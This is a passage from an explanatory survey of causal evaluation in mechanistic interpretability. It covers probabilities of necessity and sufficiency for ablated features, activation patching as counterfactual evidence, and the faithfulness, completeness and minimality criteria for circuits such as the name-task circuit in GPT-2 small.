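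Suppose the researchers test 200 prompts. They ablate the feature where it is active and steer with it where it is inactive, so sufficiency here means that steering induces a false answer.

| Feature in the normal run | Prompts | Normal answers | Answers after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 80 | all false | switched off: 68 true, 12 false |
| Silent | 120 | all true | switched on: 6 false, 114 true |

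The probability of necessity is 68/80 = 0.85, and the probability of sufficiency is 6/120 = 0.05. The answer depends on the feature both ways on the 68 prompts that the ablation corrected and on the 6 that the steering made false, so PNS is 74/200 = 0.37. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general relationship:

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(x,y)\,\mathrm{PN} + P(x',y')\,\mathrm{PS} = 0.4 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.37$$

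For each prompt, half of the evidence in this calculation comes from the normal run. The calculation assumes that setting the feature to the value it already has would change nothing, which Tian and Pearl call the consistency condition. The condition holds if "on" means the feature's own normal activation on each of the 80 prompts. If "on" instead means one fixed, strong value, some of the 80 answers might change, and the researchers would have to rerun the prompts at that value to find out.

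The figure of 0.37 averages over one group of prompts where the feature usually decides the answer and another where it hardly matters, so it doesn't mean the feature has a moderate influence everywhere. It also depends on how many prompts are in each group. If the feature were active on only 20 of the 200 prompts, with the same PN and PS, PNS would fall to 0.13. Reporting PN and PS separately is therefore more informative.

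Under the courts' threshold of 0.5, the feature is necessary for the false answers but not sufficient for them. Under a threshold of 0.9, it is neither. Switching the feature off left 12 of the 80 false answers still false, so someone who hopes to prevent false answers this way might want a much higher threshold than the courts'. The number of prompts also limits how precise the estimates are. If the 200 prompts are a random sample of the prompts of interest, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.91 for PN and from about 0.02 to 0.10 for PS.

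### Estimating the probabilities from group averages

A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same occasion. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) depends on the same individual's outcomes in both cases, and Tian and Pearl write that this joint event "can never be observed". They therefore worked out how much researchers can infer about PNS from outcome rates in whole groups.

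Suppose the 200 prompts were patients. Observation would show that the feature and the false answers always occur together. Experiments on large random groups would show the average result of turning the feature on or off for everyone. With it on, 86 of 200 answers would be false (the original 80 plus 6 more), a rate of 0.43. With it off, 12 would be false, a rate of 0.06. Tian and Pearl's formulas then give the following ranges.

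| Evidence | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation alone | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Observation, assuming no confounding | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Experimental averages alone | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.37 to 0.43 |
| Observation and experimental averages | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

The assumption of no confounding, also called exogeneity, is that the rates researchers observe equal the rates they would get by intervening:

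$$P(y_x) = P(y \mid x), \qquad P(y_{x'}) = P(y \mid x')$$

The assumption is badly wrong in this example. Every answer is false when the feature activates without intervention, but only 43% are false when researchers switch it on everywhere. Making the assumption would lead researchers to conclude that the feature is perfectly necessary and sufficient, when its sufficiency is only 0.05. The assumption will often fail inside a network, because whatever in the prompt activates a feature can also affect the answer by other routes. Researchers can check the assumption by comparing observed rates with experimental ones, as in this example.

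A different assumption, monotonicity, is that switching the feature on never turns a false answer into a true one. If it holds, observation and experimental averages together determine all three probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PN} = \frac{P(y) - P(y_{x'})}{P(x,y)}, \qquad \mathrm{PS} = \frac{P(y_x) - P(y)}{P(x',y')}, \qquad \mathrm{PNS} = P(y_x) - P(y_{x'})$$

In the example, these come to 0.34/0.4, 0.03/0.6 and 0.43 − 0.06, the same values as the direct counts. The researchers don't have to assume monotonicity here, because a prompt that violated it would have a true answer with the feature active or a false answer with the feature silent, and the normal runs contain no such prompt.

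Monotonicity rarely holds in real data, and without it an average can hide opposite effects that cancel out. Suppose that half of all answers are false when researchers switch a feature on everywhere, and half are also false when they switch it off everywhere. The average effect is zero, but the feature may either have no influence on any answer or decide every answer, making half of them false and correcting the other half. From these averages alone, PNS could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

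### Does patching show what would have happened on one prompt?

Joshi and colleagues use this gap between averages and individuals to argue against strong claims of necessity. They rely on Pearl's ladder of causation, which sorts causal questions into three levels. Evidence from a lower level doesn't settle a question at a higher one. The lowest level is association, such as whether certain activations tend to occur when a model refuses. The next is intervention, such as whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The highest is counterfactual and concerns a single past event, such as whether different activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded.

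They place activation patching on the middle rung. It shows that replacing the activations $h_S$ of some components with other values $\tilde h_S$ changes the output on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde h_S),\, x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_x\big[p(y \mid x)\big]$$

Necessity in their strict sense, which concerns a particular input $x_0$, belongs on the top rung:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

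Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what the output would have been if layer 5 had held the activation from a prompt about the Colosseum. The researcher first infers from the actual run the hidden background conditions that produced it, then changes the activation, then works out the result with the background conditions unchanged. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching carries out only the second step, and that the other two need a structural model, which describes how the variables produce one another.

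For a patient, the hard step is inferring the background conditions, because genes, diet and much else are partly unknown. A network has far less hidden background, since its weights and the prompt fix the computation, apart from small rounding differences between runs. If the model picks its words at random, the researcher can reuse the same random numbers or always take the most probable word. The network's code is then a complete structural model of how each activation affects the next. The first step is trivial because nothing relevant is unknown, and rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activation in layer 5 carries out the last two.

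A researcher can therefore directly check the inequality that Joshi and colleagues set as the standard for necessity, by running $x_0$ once normally and once with the component set to zero. Each of the 68 corrected answers is a check of this kind. Published averages are usually taken over such pairs of runs, so the researchers had individual results before they summarised them. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching in transformers coincides with a counterfactual. The two coincide when a claim names the activation, its replacement value and the prompt, and lets later layers respond as usual.

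Their argument still applies when a claim leaves any of these choices unspecified. One such choice is what stays fixed. For example, freezing later components instead of letting them respond greatly increased the measured effect of the Name Movers in GPT-2 small. The same problem arises with longer answers. If the researcher switches a feature off at the first word of a paragraph, the model may write a different second word, which then affects the words that follow. The result can depend on whether the researcher lets the model continue from its new text or keeps the original text in place.

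Researchers must also choose a replacement value, and Joshi and colleagues warn that a measured effect may partly reflect such details of the procedure. Setting the feature to zero might correct 68 answers, while setting it to its average might correct 40. Both counts would be accurate, but for different changes to the feature. Similarly, the sufficiency value of 0.05 applies only to one steering strength.

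The success rate of 0.85, from 68 successes, also describes only the tested prompts. Extending it to new prompts requires the tested ones to resemble them, and rerunning the tested prompts cannot establish that.

Labels are the hardest part of the argument to resolve. A rerun shows what would have happened if certain numbers had been different, but researchers usually want to know what would have happened if the model had not represented some concept. If the examples behind an "honesty" label also differ in formality, researchers can't tell from ablating the feature which of the two it represents. Joshi and colleagues would test the label on more examples where honesty and formality vary independently.

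### The dispute over the words in biology

Biologists have argued about whether "necessary and sufficient" correctly describes such experiments. The phrase appears in about 3,500 papers a year across genetics, cell biology and neuroscience, according to Nature (2018). Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, called this use a misapplication of formal logic.

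In logic, a condition that is necessary and sufficient for something is equivalent to it. For example, a polygon is a square exactly when it has four equal sides and four equal angles. A gene or neuron that passes both experimental tests isn't equivalent to the behaviour in this way, because others may also trigger it, and the behaviour may occur without that gene or neuron under other conditions. *The phrase "necessary and sufficient"* (European Association of Science Editors, 2018) reports that the Yoshiharas would replace the phrase in most cases with "indispensable and inducing". They apply the strict logical standard to command neurons, cells that are supposed to trigger a whole behaviour. *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (The Neurocritic, 2018) reports that by their count only three meet it, one each in the lobster, the sea slug Aplysia and the fruit fly.

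Gomez-Marin (2017), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, objects more to what neuroscientists conclude from the experiments than to the words. He accepts that intervening on a circuit can show that a behaviour depends on it. But when stimulating neurons reproduces a behaviour, it does so in a context the experimenter set up, and the animal may normally produce the behaviour under other conditions. He considers it misleading at best to say that a "necessary and sufficient" circuit explains a behaviour. He wants a stronger theory of behaviour and more attention to causes that run in both directions between brain and behaviour, rather than new terms for the tests.

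Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, defend the usual wording. They argue that geneticists use it as shorthand for the results of two experiments. A gene is necessary if a mutation that disables it blocks a process, and sufficient if a mutation that boosts it makes the process occur in excess, or at an unusual time or place. Nobody who calls a gene sufficient means that DNA in a test tube of water would carry out the process. If readers might misunderstand, authors can write that activating a type of cell is enough to trigger a behaviour when the experimenter changes nothing else.

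This is a good defence of using the words separately, and it is close to how interpretability researchers use them. Anderson and Sternberg accept more of the criticism of the combined phrase "necessary and sufficient", because when an experiment silences and stimulates a population of neurons, different neurons may account for the two results. For example, a single pair of neurons controls feeding in fruit flies. Activating one might be enough to start feeding, while stopping it might require silencing both. They suggest writing "necessary and also sufficient, as a population". The same caution applies to a set of attention heads.

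The Yoshiharas also argue that necessity can be uninformative. Destroying the neurons that move an animal's legs might make it less aggressive just by leaving it less energetic. Anderson and Sternberg reply that this is a reason for further experiments, and they distinguish permissive causes from instructive ones. A car won't move without fuel, but a full tank doesn't make it go faster than a half-full one, so fuel is permissive. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder increases the speed. Removing either one stops the car, so telling them apart requires increasing each one. The feature in the 200-prompt example looks more like fuel, at least at the strength tested, because most of the false answers depended on it but adding it elsewhere rarely produced new ones.

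The proposed replacements have the same weakness as the old terms when effects are partial. "Indispensable" fits this feature no better than "necessary", because 12 of the 80 answers stayed false without it. "Inducing" is accurate for the 6 answers that became false, but it doesn't convey that 114 others didn't.

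## What do faithfulness, completeness and minimality require of a circuit?

If researchers say that a circuit of attention heads carries out a behaviour, readers will expect those heads to produce it without the rest of the model. They will also expect the circuit to include every important component and no irrelevant ones. Wang and colleagues turned these expectations into three numerical criteria, called faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and applied them to the circuit they had found for the name task in GPT-2 small.

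### The circuit for the name task

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Each head counts only at the positions in the sentence where it does its work, so the circuit makes up just 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a position. On "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main heads work in three steps:

1. *Detecting the repeated name.* Three Duplicate Token heads, working at the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has appeared before. Two Previous Token heads and four Induction heads produce a similar signal by another route. The Previous Token heads write information about the first "John" at the position of the next word, and the Induction heads find it there.
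2. *Passing this on.* Four S-Inhibition heads carry the signal to the last position, where it keeps the Name Movers from attending to "John" (the S stands for the subject of the sentence).
3. *Copying the answer.* Three Name Movers attend to the remaining name and raise its score.

The circuit also includes the eight Backup Name Movers and two Negative Name Movers. The Negative Name Movers may reduce the model's loss on its mistakes by lowering its confidence.

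Wang and colleagues tested several of these roles separately. For the S-Inhibition heads, they patched in outputs from sentences where the repeated name was a different name, was in a different position, or both. Let $p$ be $1$ if the signal gives the original position and $-1$ if it gives the other name's position. Let $t$ be $1$ if it gives the original name, $0$ if it gives an unrelated one and $-1$ if it gives the other name in the sentence. The logit difference was then roughly

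$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. The Name Movers therefore rely more on where the repeated name is than on which name it is.

Experiments like this are needed because the three criteria test only which heads belong to the circuit. The circuit would get the same scores even if the researchers had misunderstood what every head does. The criteria also cover only attention heads, because the MLP layers ran normally throughout.

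### Faithfulness

Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. To run the circuit on a prompt $x$, the researchers mean-ablate every head outside it. The circuit's score is its average logit difference:

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{LD}(C(x))\big]$$

Faithfulness requires the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ between the full model's score and the circuit's score to be small. The full model scores 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. The 87% is a ratio of two averages, and the circuit comes close to full recovery on few individual prompts, according to *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*.

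Wang and colleagues built a smaller "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the Backup and Negative Name Movers, two of the Induction heads and one Duplicate Token head. Its gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. The full circuit's 13 extra heads therefore worsen its score on balance, probably because they include the two Negative Name Movers.

Faithfulness depends only on the net effect of everything left out. If a circuit omits some heads that help and others that hurt, the effects of omitting them can cancel, and the circuit's score will be close to the model's even though the model uses all of those heads.

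### Completeness

A faithfulness test also can't detect that a circuit is missing an alternative route. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, joined by an OR. Each is a chain of components that works only if all of them are intact. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one circuit works and 0 otherwise. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ will measure a perfect faithfulness gap of 0, because $C_1$ and the full model both score 1.

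The completeness criterion detects the omission by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. For every set of components $K$ inside the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without $K$.

| Components removed ($K$) | Score of $C_1$ without $K$ | Score of the model without $K$ | Gap |
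|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All of $C_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit $C_1$ is faithful but incomplete. The combined circuit $C_1 \cup C_2$ has a gap of 0 for every choice of $K$, because the model in this example contains nothing else. Completeness includes faithfulness as a special case, since the incompleteness score with $K$ empty is the faithfulness gap.

Testing every $K$ is impractical because a circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and each one requires two averages over many prompts. Wang and colleagues instead removed random sets of heads, whole classes such as all the Name Movers, and sets found by a greedy search for damaging ones. At each step, the search drew ten heads at random and removed the one that changed the circuit's score the most. They ran the search ten times and kept the sets with the largest gaps.

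The 26-head circuit passed with the random sets and the whole classes, where every gap was small. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's normal score. One set it found contained two Name Movers, two Induction heads and a Previous Token head. Because the sets mixed heads from different classes, the researchers could not tell what the circuit was missing.

The naive circuit also failed the easier tests, in which the researchers removed random sets or whole classes, because the full model kept much more of its performance than the naive circuit did. The greedy search produced similarly large gaps for both circuits. The evidence therefore favours the larger circuit, despite its worse faithfulness, but neither circuit meets Wang and colleagues' criterion, which requires a small gap for every $K$.

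### Minimality

The whole model is a faithful and complete circuit, so a third criterion, minimality, checks for irrelevant parts. Removing any single component $v$ from $C_1 \cup C_2$ leaves the other chain working, so the circuit's score doesn't change. A test that removed components one at a time and looked for a change in score would therefore reject every part of this circuit, even though it contains exactly what the model uses.

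Minimality therefore allows researchers to remove other components first. For every $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$, not containing $v$, for which the minimality score

$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

is large. For a component in $C_1$, they can choose $K = C_2$. The circuit without $C_2$ scores 1, and removing the component as well lowers the score to 0, so the component passes.

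All 26 heads passed in GPT-2 small, each with a minimality score of at least 1% of the model's normal logit difference. The table gives examples.

| Head | Role | Heads removed first | Score before removing the head | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | The other Negative Name Mover | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| 8.10 | S-Inhibition | The other three S-Inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 |
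| 9.6 | Name Mover | The other two Name Movers | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | The Name Movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

These scores are best compared only with one another, because the intact circuit's score is 2.62 in the same list, while the faithfulness result implies 3.10.

The minimality score doesn't depend on the direction of the change, so a head can pass without helping the model give the right answer. Removing head 10.7 improves the circuit's performance, and so does removing head 9.6 once the other two Name Movers are gone. The 1% threshold is also lenient. Removing head 9.0 changes the score by only 0.04, and only after the researchers have removed many other heads.

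The criteria are also limited because they are all tested on the same kind of sentence. Wang and colleagues checked whether they could use the circuit to predict a failure on new sentences. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, repeating the other name should confuse it. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the final one, so that both names appeared twice. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the rise. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

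### How the criteria relate to necessity and sufficiency

A faithfulness test shows whether the circuit is enough to sustain the behaviour when everything else is ablated. Researchers test whether the behaviour needs the circuit by ablating the circuit while the rest of the model runs normally. A minimality test shows whether each part is necessary within the circuit, meaning that the circuit's score depends on it once some other parts are removed.

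The original completeness criterion requires every set of components to be as necessary in the circuit as in the full model. In the OR example, a circuit with only one chain fails because that chain is necessary in the circuit but not in the full model.

Chang and Bergen (2025) note in *Bigram Subnetworks* that a circuit for one step of a task can be necessary but not sufficient, while a circuit that duplicates another can be sufficient but not necessary.

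They also object to the usual sufficiency test, which runs the circuit with nothing else active. This test cannot reveal what a circuit does if it performs a later step of a computation, because nothing supplies its input. They propose adding the circuit to a small one that researchers already understand and measuring what changes. To get that small circuit, they looked for subnetworks that predict the next word from the current word alone, which they consider about the simplest useful thing a language model can do.

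### A second meaning of completeness

Many recent papers use "completeness" for the simpler test of ablating the whole circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the formulas. Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit runs, $m(\overline{C})$ the average when only its complement runs, and $m(\varnothing)$ the average with all the components under study ablated. Then

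$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so here a lower completeness score is better. If the full model scores 3.5, the circuit alone 2.8, the complement alone 0.7 and the fully ablated model 0, then faithfulness is 0.8 and completeness is 0.2.

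This second definition is a special case of the original one, where $K$ is the whole circuit. The original covers millions of other choices of $K$ as well. When $K$ is the whole circuit, $C \setminus K$ is empty and $M \setminus K$ is the complement, so the original incompleteness score becomes $|F(\varnothing) - F(\overline{C})|$. The newer score is the same difference without the absolute value, divided by the model's normal performance.

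The newer test detects a missing chain in the OR example because the model still works with $C_1$ ablated, but it can miss a backup that depends on the circuit. Suppose a simplified name task requires the S-Inhibition heads and either the Name Movers or their backups, and a proposed circuit contains the S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers but omits the backups. Ablating this circuit makes the model fail, because the backups can't complete the task without the S-Inhibition heads, so the test doesn't detect that they are missing from the circuit.

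| Network | S-Inhibition heads | Name Movers | Backups | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alone | intact | intact | ablated | yes |
| Complement alone | ablated | ablated | intact | no |
| Circuit without Name Movers | intact | ablated | ablated | no |
| Model without Name Movers | intact | ablated | intact | yes |

The circuit is faithful, and ablating it stops the behaviour, so it gets perfect scores on both of the newer measures. That ablation leaves the backups intact, but they cannot work without the S-Inhibition heads. Removing only the Name Movers reveals that the circuit is missing the backups, because the circuit then fails and the full model does not. Researchers who report that a circuit is "complete" therefore need to specify which definition they mean, especially if someone plans to disable part of the circuit and expects the behaviour to stop.

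Arora and colleagues applied the newer measures to subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should score "like" above "likes". They ranked the neurons in the MLP layers by a gradient-based estimate of each one's effect, using 300 sentence pairs for each sentence type, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The circuits consisted of MLP neurons, so this result doesn't show which attention heads the task needs.

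### What ablating a circuit can show

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. They describe running the circuit alone as a sufficiency test and running the complement alone as a necessity test. Their circuits consist of connections between components, and their measure of faithfulness is

$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\, 1\right)$$

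where $q$ is the question, $q'$ is a corrupted version of it, and $L$ is the logit difference between the right option and the average of the wrong ones. The score is 1 if the circuit matches the model exactly. It falls by the same amount whether the circuit overshoots or undershoots, and it never drops below 0. If the model scores 4 on the question and 0 on the corrupted version, circuits that score 3 and 5 both get an NDF of 0.75.

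Wu and Barez rank the connections once for the question and once for each of nine paraphrases, build a circuit from each ranking, and keep the most faithful of the ten. On multiple-choice questions from a standard exam-style benchmark, circuits with 5,000 of the 386,713 connections in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an average NDF of about 0.6. Choosing the best of ten circuits inflates the score somewhat. But on a sample of astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 connections, so selection explains only part of the result.

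The complements scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on multiple-choice questions, much like randomly chosen circuits. They scored above 0 because a model that can no longer use the question can still rank one option above another, and it sometimes comes close to the full model's score by chance. Wu and Barez conclude that the model needs the circuits they found.

This evidence doesn't show that they found the right circuits, because complements scored equally low for all the search methods they compared. One of those methods needed about 200,000 connections to reach the faithfulness that the best method reached with 5,000. Its small circuits were poor explanations of the answers, but ablating them still broke the model. Wu and Barez accept that a circuit and its complement may both fail to reproduce the behaviour. A low complement score is more informative if ablating as many randomly chosen connections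 as the circuit contains does much less damage.

Chang and Bergen ran that control by training a mask that keeps some of a model's weights and sets the rest to zero, so that the remaining subnetwork matches the predictions that word-pair frequencies alone would give. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 0.17% of the weights were enough, not counting those that convert between tokens and vectors. The subnetwork's estimates of how improbable each token was had a correlation of 0.959 with those from word-pair frequencies. The full model's correlation was 0.632, because it also uses earlier words.

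Removing these weights from the full model badly damaged its predictions, about as much as removing a slightly larger set that the researchers had selected for preserving the model's overall performance. Removing the same number of random weights from each part of the network had almost no effect.

The control mattered because the search could also find subnetworks with high correlations in models with random weights, particularly when the researchers gave those models a trained model's token vectors. If a search has selected a subnetwork for producing a behaviour, its ability to produce that behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the trained model uses it.

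Chang and Bergen describe their subnetworks as both necessary and sufficient for basic next-word prediction, but they tested sufficiency by how well the subnetwork matched word-pair frequencies, and necessity by how well the model predicted ordinary text, a harder task, after the subnetwork was ablated. A subnetwork can pass both tests without being necessary for matching word-pair frequencies, since the model might have another way to match them.

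### Scoring circuits of every size

A single faithfulness score depends on how large the researchers allow the circuit to be. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced to compare search methods on four tasks and five models, therefore scores a whole series of circuits. Let $f(C_k)$ be the normalised faithfulness of the circuit that a method proposes when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the network. The benchmark uses two scores, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

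$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

A higher CPR is better, while the best possible CMD is 0. The two differ when a circuit outperforms the full model. A circuit for the name task can do this by leaving out the Negative Name Movers. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.7 over half the range of sizes and 1.3 over the other half. The errors cancel in the CPR, giving 1, but add up in the CMD, giving 0.3. A method with a faithfulness of 1 at every size would have the same CPR and a CMD of 0.

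*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the components that help a model do well at a task, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, even an unwanted one. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that a method can get a worse (higher) CMD for correctly identifying components with large negative effects. If it includes them early, its small circuits perform badly, even though the model uses those components.

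In practice, according to the same paper, researchers estimate the areas by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and joining the points with straight lines. Because the size scale is linear, circuits with less than a tenth of the network account for only a tenth of the range. A method therefore gains little from finding excellent small circuits unless its larger circuits are good too.

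Neither score involves ablating the circuit. In the OR example, a method that ranks all of $C_1$ ahead of $C_2$ reaches a faithfulness of 1 once the circuit is large enough to include $C_1$, and treating $C_2$ as unimportant does not lower its score. Methods therefore score well on the benchmark by finding a small set of components that is enough to sustain the behaviour, but the scores cannot show whether it is the only such set.

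### Four grades of minimality

Penalising a circuit's size during training makes unnecessary weights less likely but doesn't rule them out. Researchers still often call a circuit minimal because their method favoured small ones. Chang and Bergen, for instance, say that their size penalty ensures that their subnetworks contain nothing extraneous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four grades of minimality that researchers can check or, in some networks, prove.

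Their example is a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It combines six components with XOR ($\oplus$), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The components are

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

Equal components cancel in pairs and $v_6$ is always 0, so the network always outputs $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful here only if its output matches the network's for every input.

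| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component makes it unfaithful | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes it unfaithful | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components makes it unfaithful | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

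The full set of six components is only quasi-minimal, because removing $v_1$ changes the output but removing $v_6$ doesn't. The circuit of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ shows why testing components one at a time isn't enough. Removing $v_2$ alone makes the output wrong, because nothing cancels $v_3$. Removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves $v_1$, which gives the right output by itself.

These grades conflict with completeness if "faithful" has its usual meaning. The complete circuit in the OR example, $C_1 \cup C_2$, fails even the weakest grade, because it stays faithful when any one component is removed. The grades would instead favour $C_1$ or $C_2$ alone. Wang and colleagues avoid the conflict by letting researchers remove other components first. Hadad and colleagues leave the choice of condition open, so another solution is to require completeness as well as faithfulness. Removing any component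 of $C_1 \cup C_2$ would then make the circuit incomplete, and $C_1 \cup C_2$ would meet all four grades.

### What researchers can prove

Stronger grades of minimality take more faithfulness checks to establish. For a network with $n$ components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of checks proportional to $\log n$. Another method starts from the full network and goes through the components repeatedly, discarding each one whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. This guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow with $n^2$. For 386,713 connections, the binary search needs roughly 19 checks and the second method up to roughly 150 billion.

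Faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. In that case, a single pass through the components is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. Ordinary faithfulness isn't monotonic. In the XOR network, $v_1$ is faithful, but adding $v_2$ makes the output wrong. A real example is the name circuit, where the naive circuit is faithful if researchers accept a gap of up to 0.2, but the 26-head circuit that contains it isn't.

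Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter form of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that satisfies it still does when more of the model's components are added. This form requires the circuit's output to stay close to the model's for every input in a continuous region, and for every combination of values that the components outside the circuit could take in that region. Adding one of those components cannot make the circuit fail, because the test already covers the value that component computes.

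Monotonicity also links sets of components that are enough for a behaviour with sets that the behaviour needs. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit in the network. Hadad and colleagues prove that, when faithfulness is monotonic, the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set is also the smallest faithful circuit. For example, suppose a behaviour occurs if $a$ and $b$ both work, or if $c$ works. The smallest blocking sets are $\{a, c\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, because stopping the behaviour requires breaking both routes. The smallest set that includes a member of each is $\{c\}$, which is also the smallest faithful circuit.

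They use this result to search for the smallest circuit. A program lists the small blocking sets, then finds the smallest set of components that includes at least one from each. No faithful circuit can have fewer components than this set, so if the set is faithful, it is a smallest possible faithful circuit. In their experiments, which used blocking sets of up to three components, some of the circuits were provably as small as possible.

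Checking infinitely many inputs requires a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. Hadad and colleagues join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and the verifier computes a bound on how far apart their outputs can be. They compared this method with checking sampled inputs on four image tasks, using 100 circuits for each method on each task. For the digit task, the circuit components were single neurons. For the other tasks, they were filters, which detect patterns in an image.

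| Task | Sampled circuits that were faithful throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proven | Average time for a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

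By construction, all of the proven circuits were faithful throughout the region, which covered only small changes to the original images. They needed only a few more components than the sampled circuits. The sampled circuits took less than a second to find, but most were unfaithful somewhere in the region.

The choice of ablation caused similar failures. The researchers found circuits with zero or mean ablation, then let the ablated components take any value they could produce in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits stayed faithful, depending on the task and the type of ablation. A circuit can therefore match the model when the components outside it are set to their averages, but fail to match it when they take other values that the model produces.

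Verifiers cannot yet handle networks the size of current language models, so none of these proofs apply to the name circuit or the circuits in Llama. Even for the image networks, a proof holds only for inputs close to the chosen images and differences smaller than a tolerance the researchers set.

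## How much do circuit scores depend on how they are measured?

The name circuit's faithfulness score of 87% was measured with one ablation method. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders varied the method while keeping the model and circuit the same. The circuit scored above 100% with some versions of the method and below 0% with others. A score below 0% means that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the correct one.

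### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that any two differed in at least one of six choices. These choices are how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what to replace the activations with, at which positions to intervene, whether to use noising or denoising, and whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement.

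Ablating a connection, as in path patching, changes a head's output to only one later component. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. In that test, the output of each head in the circuit can still reach any later component, including through connections that their account leaves out.

| Change to the method | Effect on the name circuit's score |
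|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of an average | Lower, though the difference was statistically clear only when ablating heads |
| Ablate at every position instead of the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Test on sentences that introduce the repeated name first | Higher than on sentences that introduce it second |
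| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing one average by another | Much higher |

When the researchers ablated connections at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. This is a problem for the circuit, because that version of the test most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.

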